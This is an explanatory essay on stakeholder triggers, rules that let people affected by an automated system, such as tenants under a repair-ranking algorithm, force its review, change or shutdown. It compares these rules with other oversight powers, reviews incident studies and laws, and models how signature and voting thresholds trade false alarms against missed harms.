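# How stakeholders can force the review, change or shutdown of a deployed automated system

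## What a stakeholder trigger is

A stakeholder trigger is a rule that lets people affected by an automated system force the organisation running it to review, change or stop it, once enough of them ask or once measured harm passes a set level. For example, a housing association (a non-profit landlord) with 1,000 households might use software to rank tenants' reports of leaks, dead boilers and mould, with repair crews working down the list. After a year, tenants in the older blocks believe the software neglects them. Crews reach the newer blocks within days but take weeks to get to a damp bedroom in an older one, and phone staff can tell tenants only that the system sets the order. Under a stakeholder trigger, these tenants would know how many of them have to object, on what grounds, and what the association must then do.

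The association and all its figures are fictional, but its software is only a little ahead of practice. ai@cam's *AI system could predict safety problems in social housing before they happen* (2026) describes PRISM, a tool that researchers at the University of Cambridge and two local councils are developing. PRISM would combine satellite images of heat loss, building records and "soft" data such as rent arrears and logs of tenants' calls into one risk score for each property. But when Williams, Shaw and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people at English housing providers for *Aspirations and Applications of AI in Social Housing* (2025), they found that providers mainly used language models such as ChatGPT, and that predictive models for core services were mostly an aspiration.

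The association is the *operator*, the body that runs the system and applies it to people. The company that sold it the software is the *provider*. European texts use other terms. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), for instance, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls the organisation the "deployer" and uses "human operator" for the person monitoring the system.

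A tenant who dislikes the ranking can leave for another landlord (*exit*) or try to change the association from within by complaint, petition or vote (*voice*). A stakeholder trigger is a kind of voice that requires the operator to do more than reply. *The Right to AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes a "privilege right", which might only allow people to use a technology, from a "power right", which gives communities the authority to reshape it.

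### The six parts

A complete trigger settles six things: standing, grounds, threshold, remedy list, default outcomes, and the rules for restarting the system.

Standing is the right to count towards the threshold. In the housing association, each household counts once, however many people live in it. This rule excludes the repair workers, whose work the software also schedules, and the families on the waiting list, who will be affected later by the software's ranking. Another association might give both groups standing.

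Grounds are the kinds of complaint that can set off the trigger. The association's rule accepts three: that late repairs affect one group of households more than others, that the ranking relies on wrong records, and that it uses a factor the association promised to leave out. Anger about the rent is not an accepted ground. If the association doesn't publish the grounds, tenants have to guess what they must show. *Beyond Explanation* (2026), which sorts the ways a challenge to an algorithmic decision can fail, treats the need for published standards as separate from the need for an explanation of the decision.

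The threshold can be a number of people or a level of measured harm, and the association uses both. A petition takes effect when 100 of the 1,000 households sign it within 90 days. Alternatively, any single household may invoke the association's own quarterly figures, if they show one group faring much worse than the rest. For the second route the association borrows a measure from Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, a proposal for letting city residents interrupt automated traffic lights, heating and power grids. He divides the harm to a group by a baseline for that group, does the same for everyone else, and takes the ratio of the two results. Suppose that the older blocks filed 100 requests last quarter, of which 30 ran late, and the other blocks filed 300, of which 60 ran late:

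(30 ÷ 100) ÷ (60 ÷ 300) = 0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5

Mushkani uses 1.2 as an illustrative limit and leaves the real figure to local deliberation. With so few requests, the older blocks could reach 1.2 through bad luck, since it would take only 24 late repairs instead of 20. The association therefore sets its limit at 1.5, which the older blocks have just reached. Signatories need no proof if there are enough of them, while a household that relies on the figures can act alone but must provide proof.

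Once the trigger takes effect, someone must choose from the remedy list, a fixed set of responses. The association's list has four entries:

- an independent review of the ranking, with published results;
- a change to the factors that the software uses or to their weights;
- a restriction of the software to non-urgent repairs;
- a switch-off.

Signatories mark their choice from the list on the petition, and the option with the most support wins. If a household relied only on the figures, the association chooses. Without such a list, a challenge can succeed but change nothing, which *Beyond Explanation* calls "standards without remedies".

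The last two remedies work only if the association has a *fallback*, a tested and simpler way of running the service while the software is off or restricted. Here staff sort requests into urgent and ordinary, and take the oldest first within each group. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how public institutions keep control of the AI they depend on, calls this condition "retained option value", meaning that a technically, contractually and organisationally feasible alternative must remain available after the decision to adopt a technology. If the association has dismissed everyone who knew how to sort requests by hand, it cannot use the fourth remedy in practice.

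Default outcomes are what happens automatically when people miss the threshold, let a deadline pass or fail to agree. If a petition stops at 80 signatures, it lapses and the association publishes the count. If 100 households sign and the association has not begun the chosen remedy within 30 days, the software shuts down and the fallback takes over. If the two sides dispute whether a change to the weights has fixed the problem, the fallback stays in place until an independent reviewer decides. These defaults favour the tenants. A rule with the same threshold and remedies would help them far less if it kept the software running until everybody agreed.

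The association may switch the ranking back on once it has run the corrected software on last year's requests, the reviewer has confirmed that the ratio stays below 1.2, and tenants have seen the result. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, Perez (2026) writes that drafters of rules about stopping AI tend to forget the conditions for a restart. He contrasts these rules with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and set no date for its return. The planes flew again only after the regulator had specified the repairs and operators had carried them out on each aircraft.

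### Five powers that resemble a trigger

Many people besides tenants can interfere with a repair system. Perez asks four questions about any stop: what people can technically interrupt, who has the authority to do so, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. The table applies the questions about authority and evidence to the housing association, and also shows whether each power affects one case or the whole system.

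| Power | Who acts | On what evidence | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's stop button | The association's repairs manager | Her own judgement that something is wrong | The whole system |
| Human review of a decision | A member of staff, at one tenant's request | That tenant's file | One repair request |
| Order by a regulator or court | An official or a judge | An inspection, or proof in a lawsuit | One case or the whole system, depending on the order |
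| Provider's voluntary pause | The software company | Its own tests and incident reports | The system at every landlord that uses it |
| Petition for a reply | Tenants ask, the association answers | Whatever the signatories assert | Neither, unless the association chooses to act |
| Stakeholder trigger | Tenants, whose demand binds the association | The published grounds and threshold | The whole system |

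People most often think of a stop button when they speak of human control over AI. The EU's AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, but Perez points out that it doesn't specify who may order a halt or on what evidence. In practice the operator decides, and outsiders may at most advise. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school-leavers' grades, and about 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS, in a discussion of overseers who lack authority, notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

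Human review is closer to a trigger because the affected person starts it, but it can change the outcome only for that person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, in certain cases, to human intervention and to contest a significant decision that a machine alone has made about them. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) read 65 submissions on this subject to the Australian government from companies, universities, public bodies and others. The submitters disagreed about what the ability to contest a decision is, but agreed that its purpose is to protect individuals. If a tenant wins such a review, her boiler gets mended, but the ranking that put her at the bottom stays in use and her neighbour has to seek a separate review.

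Operators can exploit that gap. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems, and distinguished relief for individuals from repair or withdrawal of the system. In one case, Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans with low incomes. Nearly half of the recipients suffered substantial cuts. The state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the whole system, and gave up the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

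A regulator's order can be quick and can reach as far as a trigger, or further. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause. Late repairs, by contrast, are small harms spread over many tenants. Perez argues that courts and agencies handle such harms less well than large, systemic ones, because these institutions are slow and depend on a claimant who comes forward. Tenants can ask a regulator to inspect the ranking, but the regulator decides whether to do it.

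Providers sometimes change or suspend a product voluntarily. Pi and colleagues record that Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, restricted minors' access to its chats after press coverage and pressure from regulators, before any of the individual lawsuits against it had ended. The people affected may welcome such a step, and may even have provoked it, but they cannot require it or stop the company from reversing it. A landlord that only buys the software does not control a provider's pause either and may get no notice of it, which is one more reason to keep the fallback in working order.

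The petition for a reply looks most like a trigger because both collect signatures, but they differ in what the addressee must do. At the extreme, an appeal places no obligation on its addressees. One example is the Pause Letter of 2023, an open letter that asked AI laboratories to suspend the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Pi and colleagues count it among the disputes with little or no result, which they attribute to harms that still lay in the future and a demand that conflicted with the industry's commercial direction. *The urban right to AI (2026)*, a proposal for governing AI in public space, makes the related point that recorded disagreement gains value when residents have standing to start a review and some authority can change the decision.

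Pressure can succeed without any rule. In 2020, English students forced the government to withdraw the algorithm used to grade them that year. They had advantages that tenants with damp walls may lack: the harm was immediate, everyone knew who had caused it, and teachers' assessments were available as an alternative. The government gave way because resisting had become difficult, whereas a stakeholder trigger requires the operator to act even when it could easily ignore people.

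### Three borderline cases

In many European countries, employees elect a works council to represent them before their employer. German law requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. This veto resembles a stakeholder trigger because it binds the employer, covers the whole system and belongs to representatives of the people affected. It falls short because the council uses it when the employer introduces a system, and employees cannot use it themselves. If employees discover a year later that the scheduling software treats part-timers badly, they cannot withdraw consent by collecting signatures. They can ask the council to take up the matter, but the council can decline. An agreement between council and employer could fix both problems, for example by reopening the question of consent whenever a tenth of the workforce demands it.

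A citizens' board that may suspend a system is harder to classify. Mushkani proposes one for city services, and *The urban right to AI* envisages recurring groups of residents with authority to pause a system. Whether such a board is part of a stakeholder trigger depends largely on who can make it act. If its members choose which complaints to hear, residents gain a sympathetic authority, which is worth having, but they have no more control over it than over a regulator. A board that must take up a case when 100 households ask, and must choose a remedy by a fixed date, is part of a stakeholder trigger, even though the households cannot suspend the system themselves.

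The remaining case involves no people. In a chemical plant, sensors and shutdown valves bring the process to a safe state when a measured condition crosses a limit. The housing association could similarly let a program switch the ranking off whenever the ratio of late repairs reaches 1.5. This arrangement has a threshold, a default outcome and a fallback, and it would act faster than any petition. But nobody has standing in it, so it is an automatic safeguard, not a stakeholder trigger. Such a mechanism does nothing if the signal never comes, as Perez observes, and the signal depends on what the designers chose to measure. Tenants who have stopped reporting repairs because nobody came the last time are missing from the late-repair figures, though they can still sign a petition.

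## Why give affected people a trigger, and who stops systems now

The tenants in the older blocks can already complain to the association, ask it to review a single repair, write to a regulator or go to court. The case for also giving them a trigger rests on four claims: people affected by a system often notice harm first, operators have reasons to keep running it despite the harm, individual appeals don't change the system, and regulators and courts are slow or lack the authority to step in. All four are partly true. The claim about regulators and courts has the most evidence, and the claim about noticing harm needs the most qualification.

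Much of the evidence comes from two collections of disputes. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 40 campaigns against automated systems from news reports, court papers and public records, to see which events led an organisation to abandon a system. The systems included chatbots, hiring tools, benefit formulas and police software. Pi and colleagues studied their 43 disputes in a similar way and also recorded how operators answered their critics. They drew some of their cases from the earlier collection, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it might seem. Both teams also chose well-documented disputes, so their cases are a better guide to how a dispute unfolds than to how often one succeeds.

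### Who notices the harm

In 2023 a user of Tessa, the chatbot of the US National Eating Disorders Association, posted on Instagram that it had given her harmful advice. A vice-president of the association accused her of lying but retracted the accusation under public scrutiny, and the association shut the chatbot down. In Arkansas, a state formula cut one person's home-care hours, and that person wrote to officials asking them to switch it off and go back to human assessors. According to Johnson and colleagues, nobody in the state could explain the cut.

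But people cannot object to a system they have never heard of. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing software for more than a year before a report made it public. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were abandoned faster than systems that organisations use on people who may not know about them. People who notice harm may also misunderstand it. Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly ordered families to repay childcare benefits, using an algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Families could see the demands, but it took an audit in 2019 to confirm the discrimination.

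Lack of expertise is therefore a serious objection, but more so for some machines than for others. Perez makes this point with the last of his four questions about any stop: whose knowledge counts? Anyone can see that an escalator is hurting someone, so any bystander may press the button. In a chemical plant, an abrupt halt can cause the very leak it was meant to prevent, so trained staff have to shut the process down in sequence. A repair ranking lies in between. Tenants can reliably report that repairs are late but are less able to identify the cause, which is a reason to back their signatures with somebody's analysis. In Missouri, legal-aid organisations and researchers did this kind of analysis for a proposed home-care formula. They had nurses fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and used the results to estimate the formula's effects.

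People may not act even when a harm is obvious. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to Perez, surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The stop button was marked, and pressing it took no expertise or permission. People must do much more to petition than to press a button, so a landlord that receives no petition has learned little about whether its software works.

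### Why operators carry on

Automation usually saves its operator money or trouble, and the people it harms seldom benefit. Johnson and colleagues describe states that adopted formulas to reduce Medicaid spending and landlords that adopted software to raise rents. Some operators wanted automation because nurses and leasing agents were too sympathetic to cut hours or raise rents. Such an operator will take a complaint about harsh results as a sign that the system is working as intended.

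Operators can also make it slow and expensive to challenge them. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that it only supplied a tool and that its customers were responsible for any discrimination, but the court rejected this. Air Canada described its chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Idaho called its formula for Medicaid budgets a trade secret. Amazon continued its contested monitoring of workers while it appealed against a fine. Pi and colleagues point out that even when such a defence fails, critics have spent time and money defeating it.

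Many operators, however, do stop of their own accord. Of the 40 systems that Johnson and colleagues followed, 24 had been abandoned somewhere by the time of writing, mostly by the owner's choice. Oregon's Department of Human Services dropped a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to give up than software that other procedures depended on. The claim that operators will carry on is therefore much stronger for something like the repair ranking, which works out of sight and determines how the crews spend their day, than for a chatbot whose failures go viral.

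An operator can also have good reasons to keep a system running, because stopping a useful one does harm. When courts ruled against formulas for allocating home care, officials scrambled to replace them, for example by training human assessors, while people still needed care. In the housing association, switching the system off might slow repairs for tenants whom the ranking serves well, and who have as much at stake as the signatories but no reason to sign.

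A stop can also affect far more people than intended. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including the cyber-defenders who had been using the less restricted one. Full access did not return until 1 July. Perez uses the episode to show why being able to stop a system is not enough. Anthropic could cut access at once, but the parties disagreed about who should have the authority, what evidence would justify the order and who should make the final decision on the models' safety.

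Lawmakers have given little thought to the harm that stopping a system can cause. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that takes such harm into account. A trigger's threshold would affect how often it misfires, and the damage from each false alarm would depend on the fallback.

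### What one appeal can change

Complaints that end in a private settlement can have as limited an effect as the review of a single repair. Zoom's virtual backgrounds worked badly for users with darker skin, and the company responded only after one man's tweet about the problem went viral. It invited him to a call that convinced him it was serious about a fix, but the public never learned what it had committed to. In Johnson and colleagues' cases, disputes resolved privately were less likely to end in a solution or a withdrawal.

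Conversely, a system may be shut down without any remedy for the people it harmed. Most owners that abandoned a system after using it did not revisit the decisions it had made. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at the CVs their software had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, while hundreds of others in a similar position received no compensation. People therefore need individual appeals as well as a trigger that reaches the whole system. If tenants force a change to the ranking, someone whose ceiling came down during a six-week wait will still need to make her own claim.

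Individual appeals sometimes do change a system. One customer's dispute with Air Canada ended in compensation and a technical repair to the chatbot. A conscientious operator could treat twenty successful appeals about damp bedrooms as evidence of a fault in the ranking. In one respect this would be better evidence than a petition, because someone has checked the facts of each appeal, which doesn't happen with signatures. The argument for a trigger is strongest where nobody counts the appeals, or where the operator counts them but doesn't share the result.

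### Regulators, courts and missing authority

Idaho's Medicaid formula shows how slow the courts can be. The people whose budgets the state had cut could not inspect the formula, so they argued instead that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. Their lawyers spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time. They secured a replacement in 2017, but the state had still not fully implemented it in 2026, fourteen years into the dispute. Johnson and colleagues report that every case in which a court or agency forced an abandonment took significantly longer than the rest. Regulators may also be unable to enforce their decisions abroad. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition, but it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it falls outside their jurisdiction.

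Public authorities can act quickly when they write a new rule instead of applying an existing one. In May 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban the city's own use of facial recognition, after a campaign that began in earnest earlier that year. A critic of stakeholder triggers could conclude that residents need better laws and better-funded regulators, who can inspect a system and hear both sides before acting.

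Perez's study of incidents helps show how far authority is the problem. He took 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI systems. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without seeing each other's answers. He had fixed the questions beforehand: whether the system was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and what stopping it would have required. Where the models disagreed, he applied a set procedure and decided the hard cases himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of these, about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. The table shows what stopped it in the other 241.

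| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order by an agency or government | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The cut-off inside the system, the actual "kill switch", is the rarest of the five. Courts and agencies together carried out 99 stops. The table records who or what carried out each stop but not who demanded it, so complaints from affected people may have prompted many of these decisions.

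The 80 percent figure covers incidents in which nobody stopped the system while the harm was happening. It includes systems that were withdrawn afterwards, because the coding rules do not count withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall collided with a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop.

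Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have halted the system with a switch or a legal power but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but 506 lacked the legal or institutional authority to require it and 126 lacked the technology. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias and challenged it in court, but no institution was responsible for suspending it.

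The kind of harm matters more than these totals for anyone designing a trigger. Authority was the missing element in 92 percent of the gaps involving economic harm and 90 percent of those involving harm to society, but in only 20 percent of those involving physical harm. It was also the missing element for 87 percent of systems that only return an output, against 14 percent of those that act over several steps with little supervision. A new legal power would therefore help most with systems like a repair ranking, which produces a list that people then act on and does largely economic damage. A petition would do very little about a delivery robot that nobody can halt in time.

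These numbers are rough for several reasons. The database contains only reported incidents, most of them recent and conspicuous, and a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to appear in it. In about 80 percent of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped a system, but they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 percent. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. There is no measure of agreement for the split between legal and technical gaps.

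That split also depends on his choice to code deepfakes and other fabricated content as legal gaps, even though no technology can reliably screen them out in advance. Much of this content falls under informational harm. Dropping that whole category would leave 270 legal gaps out of 346, or 78 percent instead of 80. The finding holds, but the test is incomplete because some fabricated content also falls under economic and societal harms.

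Even if the numbers are right, they show only that somebody should have had the authority to stop these systems. Perez does not conclude that the people affected should have it. To reduce the risk that nobody can stop a dangerous system, he proposes a duty to keep systems stoppable, emergency powers over the infrastructure they run on, and access to evidence for supervising authorities and independent evaluators. The case for a stakeholder trigger also depends on his point that supervising authorities deal poorly with small, scattered harms.

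### How contested systems ended

Affected people rarely contest a system alone. They took part in 26 of the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, and in only two did they act without an organisation or public body. One was the Air Canada case, and the other was a complaint that McDonald's had collected customers' biometric data at a drive-through. The McDonald's complaint achieved little or nothing. Advocacy groups were involved in 31 disputes. Unions, professional bodies and regulators also took part, and regulators could be on either side. Critics complained to operators and regulators, sued, demonstrated, went on strike and went to the press, often trying another channel when one was blocked.

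If each dispute in Pi and colleagues' table of outcomes is counted once, under its most far-reaching result, 16 ended with the system or project abandoned, 5 with a technical repair, 9 with compensation or a change of policy, and 6 with a symbolic response or none. Another 7 were still undecided. The 16 abandoned projects include a planned data centre, so not all of them were automated decision systems.

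An abandoned product may also remain in use elsewhere or under a new name. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one place dropped it. PredPol, which sold predictive policing software, renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its product. Public records later showed that it had held contracts with dozens of other American cities.

Seven of the 16 abandonments came in the same year as the dispute. One was at Stanford, where an algorithm for distributing Covid-19 vaccines had assigned medical residents only seven of the first 5,000 doses. Like the English students, the residents knew at once that they had lost out and who was responsible, and the decision was easy to redo because the hospital could draw up another list. Pi and colleagues found that one favourable condition could not make up for the lack of another. A large coalition,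 for example, could not replace an enforceable rule. A trigger would supply the rule, but people would still have to find each other and gather evidence.

Austin, Texas, is a recent example of public pressure ending a local deployment. Its police had been testing cameras that automatically read licence plates. In June 2025, after residents and civil-liberties groups objected, city officials withdrew a proposal to extend the programme before the council could vote on it, and the programme lapsed at the end of the month. The opponents had an advantage over the tenants because the programme would stop unless the city renewed it, whereas the repair ranking will run until somebody intervenes.

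### What the law gives affected people

Perez also examined forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Of these, only the requirements in the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws cover systems already in operation. In Korea the head of a central government agency can demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. In Vietnam developers and providers must respond to a serious incident, and state agencies can require them to suspend the system. As he describes them, the seven instruments give powers and duties only to companies and public authorities, not to the people affected. His survey leaves out laws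 on older activities, such as driving and employment, that also cover AI.

The EU's AI Act lets affected people complain and get explanations, but it does not give them a trigger. Article 14 contains the stop-button requirement, and Article 26(5) obliges the operator to suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Both leave the judgement to the operator. Under Article 85, anyone who believes someone has broken the Act can complain to the supervising authority, which then decides what to do. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when an operator relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. An explanation may help tenants write a petition, but it does not oblige anyone to change the software.

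The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 14 and 26(5), are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

American law can place a duty on an agency without giving the people affected a right to enforce it. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, read 49 AI governance documents from 19 states and interviewed members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council. They asked whether each provision only binds an agency or gives a person something to invoke. North Carolina's framework for responsible use directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. A person who never receives the notice therefore has no claim, even though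 the agency has broken its instructions.

Such duties can also disappear quickly. In 2024 the federal government told its agencies to give people notice of AI use, a way to opt out, human review and an appeal. The policy that replaced this one in April 2025 kept appeals and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. Gaikwad and colleagues observe that the government's record of the AI systems it runs outlasted the requirement to tell people about them. Someone who does not know that AI played a part in a decision is unlikely to appeal on that ground.

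Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026. From January 2027, the new law will give people a right to have certain automated decisions reviewed, but only in their own cases.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, comes closer to a trigger. Platforms must regularly evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, and must involve the workers' representatives. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, including, where appropriate, modifying the system or discontinuing its use. The directive thus sets out grounds for action and some remedies, but workers can't oblige a platform to act by collecting signatures. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

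None of these laws, in force or pending, lets a set number of affected people compel an operator to review, change or stop an AI system. The nearest equivalent is the ballot initiative, a much older and more general power that lets residents of some American cities put a proposed law to a vote if they collect enough signatures. In 2020, voters in Portland, Maine, used one to tighten the city's ban on facial surveillance by public officials. An initiative has a signature threshold and a binding result, but it needs a citywide campaign and a majority of those who vote, most of whom the system may never have affected. This makes it impractical for a hundred households with damp walls who want to change how one landlord ranks its repairs.

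## How many people it should take

The housing association asks for 100 signatures from 1,000 households, but it could have chosen 20 or 300. A low threshold lets more false alarms interrupt a ranking that works, while a high one lets more real faults continue. The right number depends on how often people object when nothing is wrong, how often they object when something is wrong, and whether they decide independently.

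In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) consider a powerful AI system that serves several parties. They suggest that for some systems any one party should be able to order a shutdown, while for others all parties should have to agree. They don't say which systems belong in which group, but they see dangers in letting each party act alone. Parties who doubt the system might shut it down so often that it becomes useless, and anyone able to shut down a system that society relies on could abuse the threat of doing so. Critch and Krueger would therefore give this access only to secure and trustworthy institutions, and make it revocable.

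### Five overseers

Suppose that five overseers vote on whether to stop a system. If the system is sound, each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly voting to stop it. If it is harmful, each has a 70 percent chance of rightly voting to stop it. They decide independently. When a stop takes at least k votes out of n, and each person votes for it with probability p, the chance of a stop is

P(stop) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up over every i from k to n

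where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i people out of n. For a sound system and a rule of three votes out of five, this gives

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. Putting 0.7 in place of 0.1 gives the chance of stopping a harmful system, and the remainder is the chance of missing it.

| Votes needed | Sound system wrongly stopped | Harmful system left running |
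|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 47% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 83% |

The best row depends on how bad each mistake is and how common harmful systems are. Suppose one system in ten is harmful. If missing a harmful system is as bad as stopping a sound one, the three-vote rule has the lowest expected harm. If a miss is ten times as bad, two votes are better, and if it is a thousand times as bad, one vote should be enough. But under the one-vote rule, nearly four in five of the systems stopped would be sound.

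The 41 percent is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). If any of N people can take a step alone, and each has a probability p of wrongly favouring it, the chance that somebody takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For the five overseers, this is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41. In the model, nobody is selfish, and each person's estimate of the step's value contains a random error that is as likely to be too high as too low. But the person with the highest estimate decides what happens, and adding people makes it more likely that someone's estimate is far too high.

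The same problem arises when everyone must agree, because any one person can then block the step. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If shutting down a system takes all five overseers' votes, one who overlooks the harm keeps it running. When each overseer has an independent 30% chance of overlooking the harm, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. In Bostrom and colleagues' simulations with five people, a majority vote did almost as well as a decision-maker who knew the true value of the action.

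All these figures assume that people vote the same way whatever the rule. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible people would not. Someone who can act alone should reason that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that in that case the others probably saw a reason not to. In the post's example, 15 people have impressions that are right 75 percent of the time. If they all followed their impressions, somebody would take a harmful step 99 percent of the time. If they reason as the post recommends, each acts on a favourable impression only about 15 percent of the time, and by the post's formulas the chance of a harmful step falls to about 43 percent. The same caution means that nobody takes a beneficial step about 18 percent of the time.

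Experiments suggest that people only partly correct for the curse. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, some with elected policymakers, doctors, judges and AI researchers. Participants generally acted alone too readily, but less so when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high, because they were reluctant to be solely responsible for a bad result. The 41 percent may therefore be too high for a small panel overseeing a hospital system, but the same reluctance could make its members miss more real harm.

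An operator can also make short stops easier than long ones instead of settling on a single number of people. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) would let any member of staff who fears an extreme and imminent risk trigger a first halt, but would require more senior approval to prolong it. Mushkani's proposal for city services would let an engineer on duty stop a system for four hours, a municipal controller for 72 hours and a civic board for 30 days. If any one of the five overseers could pause a system for a day, and three had to agree to keep it off, 41 percent of votes on a sound system would lead to a pause but only 0.9 percent to a long stop. However, 16 percent of harmful systems would still end up running, unless the overseers learned something during the pause. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) is stricter about restarting. It proposes that limited restrictions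 take effect at once, on less evidence than a restart needs, and that lifting them require new evidence and independent approval.

### A thousand households

The formula also works for petitions. Suppose that 2 percent of the association's households sign when the ranking is sound, perhaps because they have had bad luck with a repair, and 8 percent sign when it is harmful. These rates are invented, but low rates are plausible because many tenants will never hear of the petition or get round to signing it. On average, a sound ranking then attracts 20 signatures and a harmful one 80.

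With these rates, the association's threshold of 100 is too high, because tenants would reach it little more than 1 percent of the time if the ranking were harmful. At a threshold of 50, fewer than one petition in ten million would succeed against a sound ranking, and fewer than one in ten thousand would fail against a harmful one. A single household is much less reliable than a single overseer at warning of harm, since 92 percent of households do nothing about a harmful ranking. The petition still works because chance differences between households largely cancel out in a group of 1,000.

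Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 rests on the same effect. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. A petition can give the right result even if most people are wrong, as long as its threshold lies between the two signing rates.

A percentage that works for one group may not work for another. For a landlord with 100 households, a 5 percent threshold would be five signatures. With the same signing rates, 5 percent of petitions against a sound ranking would succeed, and 9 percent of petitions against a harmful one would fail. On a platform with ten million users, the same threshold would be half a million signatures, which is far more than needed to rule out chance and may be more than users can collect. Facebook set an even higher threshold when it made user votes binding only if 30 percent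 of users took part.

### When people sign together

Households don't decide independently, because neighbours talk and campaigners knock on doors. Suppose the ranking is sound and repairs are late because of a shortage of plumbers, but a persuasive leaflet blames the software. If the leaflet raises the signing rate from 2 to 6 percent, the petition collects 60 signatures on average and wrongly succeeds about 92 percent of the time.

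A threshold of 50 can also fail people with a good case. Suppose the software badly harms 25 households and nobody else. All 25 sign, and the other 975 sign at the usual rate of 2 percent, which adds 19 or 20 signatures on average. The petition then reaches 50 only about 13 percent of the time.

No single signature threshold solves both problems. If a petition needs 70 signatures, a campaign like the misleading leaflet would succeed only about one time in ten, but petitions would also fail in about one in ten cases of widespread harm, and the 25 households would have practically no chance. If it needs 40, the households would succeed about 88 percent of the time, but almost every campaign like the leaflet would succeed too.

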